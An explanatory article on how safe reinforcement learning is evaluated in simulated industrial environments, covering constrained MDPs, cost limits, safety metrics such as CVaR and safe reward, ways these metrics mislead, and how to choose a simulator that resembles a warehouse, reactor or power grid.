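# How safe reinforcement learning is evaluated in simulated industrial environments

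## Reinforcement learning, safety constraints and industrial control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to control something by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that certain events stay rare or never occur, during learning, afterwards or both. In a warehouse or a chemical plant, those events include collisions and runaway reactions. An agent learning by trial and error on real equipment could cause them, so researchers test most safe methods in simulators. Some of these imitate industrial systems, and others are video games. Interpreting a test requires knowing how it defined "safe", which takes a small amount of mathematics.

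### A vehicle on a warehouse grid

*Towards safe reinforcement-learning in industrial grid-warehousing* (Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo, 2020), for example, introduces a simulator of an automated warehouse. The containers stand in one large block, and small vehicles called taxis drive across the top, picking up goods and taking them to delivery points.

At each step the taxi is in some state, which might include its position and speed, the positions of the other taxis and the place it has to reach. It takes an action, such as speeding up, slowing down or moving in one of the available directions, including diagonals. The simulator returns a new state and a reward. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and in current work it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task. The taxi starts anywhere on the grid with an order to retrieve something, earns a reward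 on reaching the goods, receives a delivery order, and earns a larger reward at the destination. Other taxis share the surface and the grid has edges, so every move carries some risk of a crash.

The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, pick-up earns 1 and delivery earns 10, a direct route through a busy aisle that reaches the goods at step 10 and the delivery point at step 30 has a return of about 8.30. A quieter route that reaches them at steps 15 and 45 has a return of about 7.22. If the taxi hits another taxi after pick-up on 2% of its trips through the busy aisle, and a collision ends the episode, the average return of the direct route drops only to about 8.15. An agent that maximizes return will therefore take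 the busy aisle every time and crash about once in fifty trips.

The learning algorithm is working correctly in this case. The reward counts a crash only as a lost delivery, so saving fifteen steps is worth a 2% chance of losing one.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard remedy is to record unsafe events in a signal of their own, the cost, and to put a limit on it. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) In symbols, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

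maximize J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d

where r is the reward, c is the cost of a step, d is the cost limit and E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. The control literature sets a small trap for readers at this point. Control engineers usually minimize a "cost" that is just reward with the sign flipped, and Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, follow that habit. It is a different thing from the safety cost c.

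If each collision has a cost of 1, costs are undiscounted, and d is 0.01, always taking the busy aisle breaks the constraint because its expected cost is 0.02. The best policy that meets the constraint takes the busy aisle on half of the trips, chosen at random, and the quiet route on the rest. Its expected cost is exactly 0.01 and its return is about 7.69. This policy counts as safe even though it crashes on average once in a hundred trips. Maximizing return tends to push the expected cost up to the limit.

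Bloor and colleagues note more generally that a CMDP keeps the expected cost below a threshold over many episodes but does not prohibit individual violations. The average also doesn't show how the violations are spread. In a thousand trips, ten trips with one collision each and one trip with ten collisions both average 0.01 collisions per trip, though a warehouse manager would judge them differently. Discounting also reduces the weight of later violations. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the discounted cost, so a reported cost is hard to interpret without knowing whether the evaluator discounted it.

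If costs are never negative, setting d to zero requires violations to have probability zero. But a learning algorithm estimates the average cost from a finite number of episodes, so its estimate can be zero even when violations are possible. For example, a taxi that crashes on 2% of its trips has about a 13% chance of completing 100 trips without a crash.

### Safety on average and safety at every step

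Constraints on probabilities fall between a limit on the average and a flat prohibition. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and Bloor and colleagues between them describe the forms below.

| Constraint | In symbols | Meaning for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[Σ c] ≤ d | Collisions per trip average at most d |
| Probability per episode | P[Σ c ≤ d] ≥ ζ | At least a share ζ of trips stay within the limit |
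| Probability per step | P[sₜ is safe] ≥ 1 − δ | At any given step, the chance of being in an unsafe state is at most δ |
| Every step | c = 0 at every t | No collisions |

Even when the per-step probability of a violation is low, most long episodes can contain one. If δ were 0.1% and violations at different steps were independent, about 63% of thousand-step episodes would contain at least one violation.

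Bloor and colleagues distinguish statistical safety, where a constraint holds in expectation, from hard safety, where it holds at every time step. They also distinguish training safety (how the agent behaves while it explores) from deployment safety (how the finished policy behaves in use). They write that process plants typically require hard safety in both phases. Standard constrained methods mainly offer statistical safety for finished policies. This mismatch is the main reason to read claims of "safe" performance carefully.

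Most power grid constraints must also hold at every instant, according to Su and colleagues, including equipment limits and the balance of power at each node. But some voltage and line limits can be exceeded briefly, and in planning or storage problems the operator may care about a long-run average. Treating constraints as hard is therefore a sound default for industrial plants, but an evaluator still has to check each one.

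The distinction between safety in training and safety in deployment exists because an ordinary reinforcement learning agent discovers that a state is bad by entering it. Andersen and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision process in which one action leads to a catastrophic state, and an agent that explores freely will sooner or later take that action. If the agent learns only in a simulator, its crashes do no real damage and only deployment safety matters. If it learns on real equipment, or continues learning after installation, both matter. The term "safe reinforcement learning" does not specify which kind of safety is meant. A 2015 definition, quoted by Su and colleagues, requires safety during "the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify by covering either.

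### How plants are run now

A learned policy has to compete with a controller that already works. In automated warehouses, this is usually an expert system made up of if-else rules and conventional path-finding algorithms. According to Andersen and colleagues, its one large advantage is that an engineer can write the safety bounds directly into the rules. However, the rules do not adapt, any change to the warehouse requires extensive new testing, and hand-written rules are very unlikely to be optimal in such a complicated system.

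Chemical plants that work in batches use operation recipes. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, give the example of filling and emptying a tank. The feed pump runs at a set rate until the level reaches a set height, then stops. After a set time, the outlet valve opens by a set percentage and stays open until the level falls below a set mark. Experts choose these five numbers, largely from experience.

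Under the recipe there is nearly always a PID controller (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative). It takes the error e, the gap between a measured quantity and its target value or setpoint, and computes the input to the plant as

u = u₀ + Kₚe + Kᵢ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

where u₀ is the input that would hold the plant at its target. The three gains K weight the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. Most chemical plants leave out the last term. Engineers also stack these loops: a slow one watches the temperature of a reactor and sets the target for a fast one that controls the temperature of its cooling jacket.

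*Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) repeats an estimate that over 95% of the loops in process control are PID loops. In 2018 the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) polled the members of its industry committee, most of them from industry, and 91% rated the impact of PID control as high (IFAC, 2019). The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) attributes this success to three things: PID works reasonably well almost everywhere, generally needs no model of the process and is fairly easy to tune. But Brandner and Lucia call the tuning cumbersome. They also note that a PID controller cannot take a safety constraint such as a maximum reactor temperature into account while it runs, so the engineer can only choose gains that make a breach unlikely.

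Model predictive control, or MPC, can. At every sampling instant it uses a model f of the plant to solve a planning problem over the next N steps:

minimize F(x_N) + Σₖ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ)

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) and g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 for each step k of the plan

Here x is the state of the plant, u the input, ℓ the penalty for poor performance at a step, F a term for what happens after the plan ends, and g the constraints. The controller applies the first input of the plan, measures the plant again and solves the problem again. Since g applies at each step, MPC is designed for the every-step form of safety. In the IFAC poll, 62% rated MPC's impact as high, and 85% expected it to be high five years later, compared with 78% for PID. MPC is limited by its model, since a crude model gives bad plans and a detailed one can make the optimization too slow to finish before the next input is due.

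A learned controller can produce an action almost at once because the heavy computation was done during training. It can learn from a simulator that is too complicated to optimize over directly, and it can cope with strongly nonlinear behaviour, which PID theory assumes is absent. Bloor and colleagues describe a bioprocess study in which a policy trained on an approximate model, and then adapted to the true dynamics, outperformed nonlinear MPC. They also describe a real deployment in which an agent learned from a PID controller's records to manage the acidity of open algae reactors and was then fine-tuned daily on site. There are still few results from outside simulation, and not all of them are good. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned controller on an industrial heating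 network ran stably but performed well below its simulated results.

Operators can get some of the benefit of reinforcement learning while keeping their existing controller. Brandner and Lucia let the agent choose the numbers in the recipe and the PID gains, but not change the structure of the recipe or the controller. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) used an agent in a simulator to find good settings for two parameters, then used those settings in a plain PID controller. These approaches give the agent fewer ways to do harm and produce a result that an engineer can read.

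### The main families of safe methods

The oldest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. In the taxi example, the busy aisle remains the better choice until the penalty reaches about 47 per collision, above which the agent avoids the aisle altogether. Nobody knows this threshold beforehand, and Bloor and colleagues warn that good penalty coefficients are hard to find and do not guarantee that the policy will satisfy the constraint.

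With a Lagrange multiplier, the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training. The agent maximizes J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), while the multiplier λ rises when the cost is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the cost is under it. In the taxi example, λ would move towards 47, the value at which the two routes score equally. Near that value, small changes in λ switch the preferred route, so the cost can repeatedly cross the limit.

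Constrained policy updates restrict the size and direction of each learning step. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the best-known example, keeps each new policy close to the last one and picks a change that should keep the expected cost within the limit. CPO estimates this cost from sampled episodes, so an update can still break the limit. The constraint also applies only to the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it.

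Risk-averse exploration steers the agent's trials towards safer actions. Andersen and colleagues score each action's risk using the randomness of the policy in that state and the action's expected return. The method should make bad trials less frequent, but it cannot rule them out.

An agent can also practise in a learned model, a neural network trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. Andersen and colleagues train theirs on observations of the warehouse's expert system, so that the agent can make its early mistakes in the model without damaging real taxis. But a competent expert system rarely crashes a taxi, so its records contain little about the states that matter most for safety.

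Safety filters sit between the policy and the plant. They check each action the policy proposes and block or change it if it looks unsafe. Unlike the other families of methods, they can act on a single step, so they are a natural candidate when a plant has hard safety constraints.

Su and colleagues sort methods by whether they guarantee that the agent respects a hard constraint or merely encourage it to. Penalties and Lagrange multipliers encourage compliance, while several kinds of filter guarantee it. Su and colleagues caution that a constraint that holds in theory may still fail on real equipment, because the model behind the guarantee differs from the plant.

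### What "industry-near" means

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulators that their makers call "industry-near". The phrase goes back to *Towards Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Industry-near Environments* (Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo, 2019), which introduced Deep Warehouse, a warehouse simulator for "industry-near testing of autonomous agents". The paper never defines the term, and uses it sometimes for the simulator and sometimes for real sites where an interruption would be expensive.

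The paper states that its simulator "can accurately model real warehouse environments at high speed", but its conclusion says that the simulator does not behave identically to a real system, though it is adequate for determining training time and performance. The reported comparison with real warehouses is of speed, with the simulator completing about a thousand times more taxi operations per second on a single processor core. This comparison does not show whether simulated taxis collide as often as real ones, or for the same reasons.

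A good result in an industry-near simulator is best read as evidence that a method can handle the kinds of task, constraint and hazard found in an industrial system. It does not give a failure rate for any particular plant. *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"* (2016) sets a precedent for this modest reading. It presents a simulator that does not approximate any real system but is meant "to pose the same hardness and complexity". Andersen and colleagues made no stronger claim in 2019. They listed questions that remained open before any safe deployment, including how to keep the agent within defined safety boundaries and what it would do if a fire broke out or two taxis collided.

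## Defining a catastrophic state and choosing what to measure

To count collisions between warehouse taxis, an evaluator needs a rule that a computer can apply at every moment of every episode. Defining a collision as two taxis touching leaves open whether a brush at walking pace counts the same as a crash at full speed, whether three brushes in a row are one event or three, and whether the episode ends at the first contact. The same recording can yield very different failure rates depending on these choices.

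### Terminal and recoverable events

A runaway reaction is terminal because the controller cannot undo it. A tank level slightly above its mark is recoverable, and the operator will want to know how long it stays there.

For terminal events, the natural quantity is the probability of ever entering the catastrophic state. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, specify a set of unsafe states U, a time horizon T and a bound δ, and require that

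P[ sₜ is in U for some t ≤ T ] ≤ δ

One example is a pendulum that starts above the horizontal and must balance upright without making a full swing. A controller that makes a full swing fails, even if it then balances the pendulum perfectly.

A failure probability means very little unless the definition of failure includes a horizon, because a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long run.

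Majumdar and colleagues point out that this constraint cannot be written as a limit on an additive or average cost, which is the form that standard constrained methods use. The difficulty arises when the cost depends only on the current state, since a ten-step visit to the unsafe set then costs ten times as much as a one-step visit. An evaluator can avoid it by charging 1 for the first entry and nothing afterwards. The mean episode cost then equals the share of episodes that entered the unsafe set. (A learning algorithm would need an extra state variable recording whether the entry had already happened.)

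The cost of a recoverable event can be binary or graded. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks, mostly uses binary costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses versions of these tasks in which a robot receives a cost of 1 for each collision or, in the running tasks, for each step above a speed limit. A robot 1% over the limit therefore receives the same cost as one moving at twice the limit.

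A graded cost, such as degrees above a maximum temperature, captures severity but mixes it with duration when summed over time. Ten degree-minutes could be one minute at ten degrees over the limit or ten minutes at one degree over. Severity cannot be recovered from a log of zeros and ones, so the safest course is to log the raw physical quantity, from which the evaluator can later compute a binary or a graded cost.

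### An exact violation rule

The evaluator also has to decide how much contact to tolerate and when to check for it. In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) give a rule exact enough to copy. They test controllers that plan from camera images in five simulated tasks. A separate program applies the same geometric rule to every controller and marks an episode as a violation if any measured quantity exceeds its bound.

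| Task | Quantity | When the program checks | Largest value allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: move a disc between two rooms | Overlap with an obstacle in one step | Along the commanded path and at the resulting position | 0.501 pixels |
| TwoRoom | Total overlap added during the episode | Along the commanded path | 1.001 pixels |
| TwoRoom | Consecutive steps with overlap | Every control step | 2 steps |
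| PointMaze: cross a maze | Overlap with a wall or forbidden zone | Along the commanded path | 0.000001 simulator units |
| Reacher: move a jointed arm | Overlap of the arm with a forbidden zone | Every physics substep | 0.000001 m |
| PushT: push a T-shaped block | Overlap with a forbidden zone, or distance outside the workspace | Every physics substep | 0.001 pixels |
| Cube: move a cube with a gripper | Overlap with a forbidden zone, or distance outside the workspace | Every physics substep | 0.000001 m |

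Only TwoRoom has a real tolerance. In the other four tasks the bound merely absorbs rounding errors, so any genuine overlap is a violation.

The three TwoRoom bounds exclude different behaviour. Three separate overlaps of 0.4 pixels each pass the single-step bound, but the episode fails because they total 1.2 pixels. Three consecutive overlaps of 0.1 pixels total only 0.3 pixels, but the episode fails because the contact lasted three steps. Two consecutive overlaps of 0.4 pixels pass all three bounds. An engineer could write the same kind of rule for a reactor, with bounds on the highest temperature, the total excess and the number of consecutive high readings.

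The "physics substep" entries are included because many logs miss what happens between control steps. A controller acts at each control step, and the simulator computes the motion in smaller substeps in between. If the program checks for violations only at control steps, ten times a second, an arm tip moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres between checks. It could cross a forbidden zone 10 centimetres wide without being logged.

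Checking the commanded path catches collisions that the resulting position does not show. When a command would drive the TwoRoom disc into a wall, the simulator cancels the part of the movement that points into the wall and lets the disc slide along it. In a diagnostic test of 300 runs, a planner with no safety check reached its goal 67.7% of the time, but 89 of its 203 arrivals broke the rule, so it arrived safely in only 38.0% of runs. When Deng and colleagues made the disc stop at first contact instead of sliding, the same planner's arrivals fell to 39.0%. Much of its apparent success therefore depended on the simulator letting the disc slide, and a real taxi that drives into a rack would not slide along it this way.

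### Formulas for the main measures

Suppose the evaluator runs N episodes. Episode i lasts Tᵢ steps and has cost cᵢₜ at step t, so its total cost is Cᵢ = Σₜ cᵢₜ. Let vᵢₜ be 1 if step t of episode i breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. The notation 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | (1/N) Σᵢ Cᵢ |
| Share of steps in violation | Σᵢ Σₜ vᵢₜ / Σᵢ Tᵢ |
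| Share of episodes in violation | (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Cᵢ > 0] |
| Probability of a violation-free episode | (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Cᵢ = 0] |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α | (1/k) × the summed cost of the k costliest episodes, where k = αN |
| Cumulative violation during training | Σᵢ Cᵢ over every training episode |
| Cumulative excess during training | Σᵢ max(Cᵢ − d, 0) over every training episode |

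All of these are estimates from a sample. The formulas for violation-free episodes assume that every violation has a positive cost.

CVaR is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. With 100 episodes and α at 0.05, it is the average of the five episodes with the highest costs. Some authors label the same quantity "95% CVaR", so a reader should check which tail the number describes.

The cumulative measures include the early episodes, when an untrained agent tends to do most of its damage. The excess version subtracts the cost limit d from each episode's cost and counts negative results as zero, so that episodes under the limit don't offset those over it.

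### Two controllers with the same average

Which controller looks safer can depend on the measure. Suppose an evaluator runs two controllers for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, with a cost of 1 for every step in violation. Controller A has a cost of 20 in every episode. Controller B has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 200 in the other 10. Both average 20 per episode and pass a limit of 25 on average cost.

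| Measure | A | B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| Share of steps in violation | 2% | 2% | Tie |
| Share of episodes in violation | 100% | 10% | B |
| Probability of a violation-free episode | 0% | 90% | B |
| Share of episodes with a cost above 25 | 0% | 10% | A |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 20 | 200 | A |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 20 | 40 | A |
| Cumulative violation, if these episodes were the whole of training | 2,000 | 2,000 | Tie |
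| Cumulative excess over 25, on the same assumption | 0 | 1,750 | A |

If the evaluator counts episodes whose cost exceeds a threshold, the ranking of A and B reverses when that threshold reaches 20. Below 20, all of A's episodes exceed the threshold and only a tenth of B's do, so B looks safer. From 20 to just under 200, none of A's episodes exceed it and a tenth of B's still do, so A looks safer. CVaR favours A at every level below 100%. At 100%, CVaR equals the mean, so A and B tie.

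The better controller for a plant depends on how damage grows with cost. If any contact stops the production line for an inspection, A causes 100 stoppages and B causes 10. If the cost counts seconds above a safe reactor temperature, 20 seconds may do no harm while 200 ruin the batch. A does less damage when damage rises more than proportionally with the cost of an episode. For example, if damage equals the square of the cost, A averages 400 per episode and B averages 4,000.

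B's average is also the less certain of the two. B's costs have a standard deviation of 60, so the 95% confidence interval for its mean runs from about 8 to 32, which includes values well over the limit. If each of B's episodes has an independent 10% chance of going badly, B would fail a 20-episode test about a third of the time.

Real cost distributions often look more like B's than A's. Li and colleagues attribute this to cascades, in which a robot that has just hit something is more likely to be in a hazardous position and so collides again. They study how to learn a safety constraint from comparisons between pairs of runs. The standard model for this tends to infer a symmetric distribution, which misses the high-cost tail. Policies trained on its estimates had a true mean cost of 27 against a limit of 20 on one navigation task, and 51 against a limit of 40 on another.

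The mean cost alone would not distinguish A from B, but reporting it with the share of violation-free episodes and a CVaR would show how they differ.

### Measuring lapses and recoveries

During training, the cost can exceed the limit many times, and a total does not show how long each violation lasted. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) proposes three measures to address this. It divides training into epochs of 20,000 steps and compares the mean episode cost in each epoch with the limit d.

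- Violation frequency = the share of epochs in which the mean episode cost exceeds d, counted after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety = e − s, where the lapse begins at epoch s and the cost is back within the limit at epoch e.
- Reward preservation = J_after / J_before, the return after the recovery divided by the return before it.

CSPO is a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that acts only while the policy is over the limit. The correction accounts for how sharply the expected cost changes with the policy. On PointGoal, in which a simple robot drives to a target past hazards, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to return to safety, while PPO-Lag, a standard Lagrangian method, took 7.1. Both kept essentially all of their reward. With 1,000-step episodes, these times are about 62 and 142 episodes, so even the faster method spends a long time over the limit.

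Time to safety and the number of violations can rank methods differently. On HalfCheetah, a running task, a rival method called APPO recovered in 3.2 epochs and CSPO in 8.2, but APPO averaged about 84 violations and CSPO about 40. Someone choosing between them for a real machine would need both measures.

These measures treat an epoch as safe if its average is within the limit, so when d is 25, an epoch of episodes with 24 violations each counts as safe. The result also depends on how the bad episodes are distributed across epochs. If controller B's 100 episodes form five epochs of 20, with two bad episodes in each, every epoch averages 20 and the violation frequency is zero. If all ten bad episodes are in one epoch, that epoch averages 100 and the violation frequency is 20%.

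Leaving out the first 30% of training is reasonable when the agent learns in a simulator. If the agent learns on real equipment, this would omit some of the most dangerous episodes, so the evaluator should use cumulative violation instead.

Reward preservation is a ratio, so it becomes unreliable when returns are near zero or negative. If a return improves from −2 to −1, reward preservation is 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the agent lost half its performance. On CarButton, where CSPO's final return was only 0.70, the standard deviation of reward preservation across seeds was 0.35, compared with 0.003 on PointGoal, where returns were above 20.

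### What a cost limit of 25 means

The customary cost limit in Safety Gymnasium is 25 per episode, and Belouadah and colleagues used it on all nine of their tasks. In navigation tasks with 1,000 steps and a cost of 1 per collision, this allows an average of one collision every 40 steps. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, the robot could hit something every four seconds and still count as safe. In the running tasks, the same limit allows 25 steps above a set speed, which is probably much milder than 25 collisions.

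The number also depends on discounting. If 25 collisions are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, their discounted total is only about 2.5 when γ is 0.99.

Li and colleagues argue against using one limit for every task. They set the limit at 5 in their running tasks and at 20, 35 and 40 in three navigation tasks of increasing difficulty. They write that a uniform limit would barely constrain the agent in easy tasks if it were loose and would make hard tasks infeasible if it were tight. They report that an experiment with a uniform limit confirmed this.

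The CSPO results support the first half of that argument. With a limit of 25 on every task, CSPO's final mean cost was between 23.4 and 24.4 on the four navigation tasks, just under the limit. On the running tasks Hopper and Swimmer it was 7.1 and 4.8, so the limit hardly constrained the final policy. The limit still mattered for some methods, since PPO-Lag ended above 30 on Swimmer. The results give less support to the second half. CSPO met the limit of 25 on PointButton, while Li and colleagues allow 40 on the counterpart task, although the two papers may have used different versions.

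The hardest task gets the loosest limit because this makes the benchmark more informative for comparing algorithms, but a plant cannot tolerate more collisions just because its task is hard.

A plant's limit should be based on how much harm its operator will accept. Suppose a warehouse has 50 taxis, each making 500 trips a day on 300 days a year, and its manager will accept one collision a year. The limit is then one collision in 7.5 million trips, or about 0.00000013 collisions per trip. The customary limit of 25 is nearly 200 million times larger. Meeting that limit may be a good research result, but it gives almost no information about whether the warehouse could use the policy.

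### Setting the limit at zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that the limit on catastrophic events should be zero because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They also argue that a positive limit turns part of the safety requirement into a setting that researchers can tune.

Existing algorithms handle a cost limit of zero poorly. When a policy exceeds the limit, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. With a limit of zero, it can spend much of training doing this. In a Lagrangian method, cost can never fall below a limit of zero, so the multiplier can only rise, and the result depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value.

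At each update, SB-TRPO (Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation) calculates the largest cost reduction available in one small step. It requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction (75% in the main experiments), which leaves the rest of the step free to improve reward.

Wagner and colleagues compared it with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with every limit at zero. They report the probability of a violation-free episode and a combined measure, safe reward:

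safe reward = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ · 1[Cᵢ = 0]

where Rᵢ is the return of episode i. An episode with any violation contributes nothing. If controllers A and B both earned a return of 10 in every episode, A's safe reward would be 0 and B's would be 9.

The results for Point Goal, a harder version of the drive-to-a-target task, show the trade-off:

| Method | Violation-free episodes | Safe reward | Mean episode cost |
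|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 18 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 | 8.7 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 9.3 |
| PPO-Lag | 47% | 1.3 | 42 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 | 88 |

C-TRPO and CPO were the safest of these five and had negative returns. The robot gains reward by approaching the goal and loses it by moving away, so a negative return suggests that they avoided hazards largely by not doing the task. SB-TRPO did the task better but still had a violation in about a third of its episodes. Those episodes must have had an average cost of about 56, which makes SB-TRPO a milder version of controller B. Its average cost over all episodes would also have met the customary limit of 25.

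SB-TRPO did much better on the easier tasks, with 98% to 100% of episodes free of violations in Car Circle, Hopper and Swimmer. On the four Push and Goal tasks, the figure was between 66% and 79%. The best result by any method on those four was 93%, by CPO on Car Push, again with a negative safe reward. A reported score of 100% can still include violations. For Hopper, the violation-free probability is given as 1.0 but the mean cost is 0.00028, so at least one episode contained a violation and the 1.0 is rounded.

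The comparison probably favors SB-TRPO somewhat, because the other methods ran with their library's default settings and most were designed with positive limits in mind. But when Wagner and colleagues reran them with a limit of 15, they became clearly less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety fell. A limit of zero is the right specification for a catastrophic event, but setting that limit in these experiments did not come close to achieving it.

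### Definitions that mislead

Safe behavior can produce negative rewards, so an evaluator can't count every negative reward from a simulator as a catastrophe. The reward for a temperature controller is often minus the squared distance from the setpoint, which is negative at almost every step, even during normal operation. In Safety Gymnasium, a robot that backs away from a hazard can lose reward for moving away from its goal, so this definition would penalize it for being careful. Similarly, in Atari games, an evaluator must choose which losses count as catastrophes.

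The opposite mistake is to treat task success as evidence of safety. On Reacher, the planner with no safety check reached its target in 81.5% of episodes, but it reached the target without a violation in only 8.5% of all episodes.

Safe reward has a related flaw, which is that a violating episode scores zero and so beats a safe episode with a negative return. CPO's raw return on Point Goal was −1.5 and its safe reward was −1.3, so counting the unsafe episodes as zero improved its score. Wagner and colleagues partly guard against this by excluding methods with negative safe reward when they mark the best safety figures.

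If the episode ends at the first failure and each violating step has a cost of 1, no episode can cost more than 1. Controller A's mean cost becomes 1 and B's becomes 0.1, so B now scores better, whereas the two were previously tied. The data also no longer include the cascades that Li and colleagues describe, and CVaR can't capture the high-cost tail it is meant to measure. Ending the episode is appropriate for a terminal event such as an explosion, but for a recoverable event it discards the difference between a minor collision and a pile-up.

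Ending episodes early can also teach the agent to fail. Suppose a taxi loses 1 point per step until it delivers its goods, and delivery takes 45 steps. A taxi that crashes at step 5 gets a return of −5, while one that completes the delivery gets −45. Unless the crash carries a penalty of more than 40 points, the agent learns to crash as soon as possible.

Deng and colleagues check each run for safety only until it reaches the goal. In one Cube run, a 25-step plan would have reached the goal after four steps and later drifted out of the workspace. Under their rule, the plan counts as safe because the episode would have ended before the drift. In a plant, the plan would be safe only if something stopped the robot at the goal.

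An agent that stands still can earn an excellent safety score. Deng and colleagues therefore report the safe arrival rate, the share of episodes that reach the goal without a violation. On TwoRoom, a controller that switches into a recovery mode when it predicts danger had a violation rate of 2.0%, slightly below Risk-Triggered Search's 2.3%. But it arrived safely in 74.7% of episodes, compared with 88.2% for Risk-Triggered Search. In nearly a quarter of its episodes, the recovery controller neither committed a violation nor reached the goal.

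They also compared two ways of correcting a dangerous command in PointMaze. The first makes the smallest safe change, which means stopping if the command points straight at a wall. The second also penalizes a loss of speed, so it tends to steer along the wall. With the second method, decisions to stand still fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per episode and safe arrivals rose from 72.1% to 75.8%, but violations also rose, from 7.6% to 9.1%. An evaluator who looked only at violations would have chosen the first method, despite its lower rate of safe arrivals.

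Even the safe arrival rate can reward inactivity if the tasks are too easy. In 388 of the 997 Cube test tasks, the cube started close enough to its goal to count as a success, so a gripper that never moved would have succeeded in 39% of the tasks. Deng and colleagues therefore also report results for the other 609. An evaluator can easily find this problem by running a controller that does nothing and recording its scores. In many industrial systems, the same test will also show that inaction is dangerous. For example, a reactor that produces heat can run away if its controller leaves the cooling valve where it is.

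## Choosing a simulator that resembles the plant

A violation rule can only detect events that the simulator can produce. If a simulated reactor cools the moment its valve opens, a controller that would overshoot on the real reactor can pass every test. Before running any episodes, an evaluator should therefore compare the simulator with the plant on the features that cause accidents.

### Seven checks

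- Dynamics and delays: a heat-producing reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so the last few degrees before a runaway matter more than the first few. A delay between an action and its visible effect invites overcorrection.
- Disturbances: feeds change, valves stick and lines fail. The test should include disturbances larger than any the agent met in training.
- Hidden variables: no sensor reports the wear on a bearing, and a controller may have to infer it from past readings.
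- Types of action: starting a pump is an on/off decision and setting its speed is a continuous one. Many learning algorithms handle only one type.
- Simultaneous constraints: cutting the flow into a tank stops it overflowing but may starve the next unit. A simulator with one constraint cannot show this conflict.
- Episode length: wear that builds up over weeks will not appear in a one-day episode.
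- An existing controller: a failure rate of 2% is hard to judge without knowing whether the current controller would have failed in 1% or 10% of the same episodes.

### The main kinds of simulator

Researchers first test most safe reinforcement learning methods on robot navigation. According to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), Safety Gym runs on the MuJoCo physics engine and became one of the field's most popular public benchmarks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it by adding tasks with several agents.

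Other simulators come closer to a factory or a utility. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) models single pieces of chemical equipment, while the much older Tennessee Eastman process models a whole section of a plant. Siemens engineers based the Industrial Benchmark on their experience with gas and wind turbines (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017, *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*). *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) simulates electricity transmission networks. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) covers operations planning, which includes scheduling production, maintenance and deliveries.

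| Simulator | Episode | Actions | Disturbances and hidden variables | Safety constraints | Controller for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 1,000 steps in the usual tasks | Continuous | Layout varies between episodes | One cost, for collisions or speeding | None |
| PC-Gym (reactor) | 60 steps, 25 minutes | Continuous | Sensor noise, and disturbances that the user defines | Limits that the user defines | MPC with a perfect model |
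| Tennessee Eastman | 960 steps, 48 hours | Continuous | 21 disturbances, some flows unmeasured | Pressure, temperature and levels | A set of separate control loops |
| Industrial Benchmark | Set by the evaluator | Continuous | Noise, delay and hidden states | None | None |
| RL2Grid | About 8,600 steps, one month | Switching or continuous, depending on the task | Line failures and maintenance | Line and generator limits, no isolated sections | Simple operators' rules |
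| SafeOR-Gym | 6 to 168 steps | Mixed in several tasks | Almost none | Several per task | Exact optimum, and reorder rules for one task |

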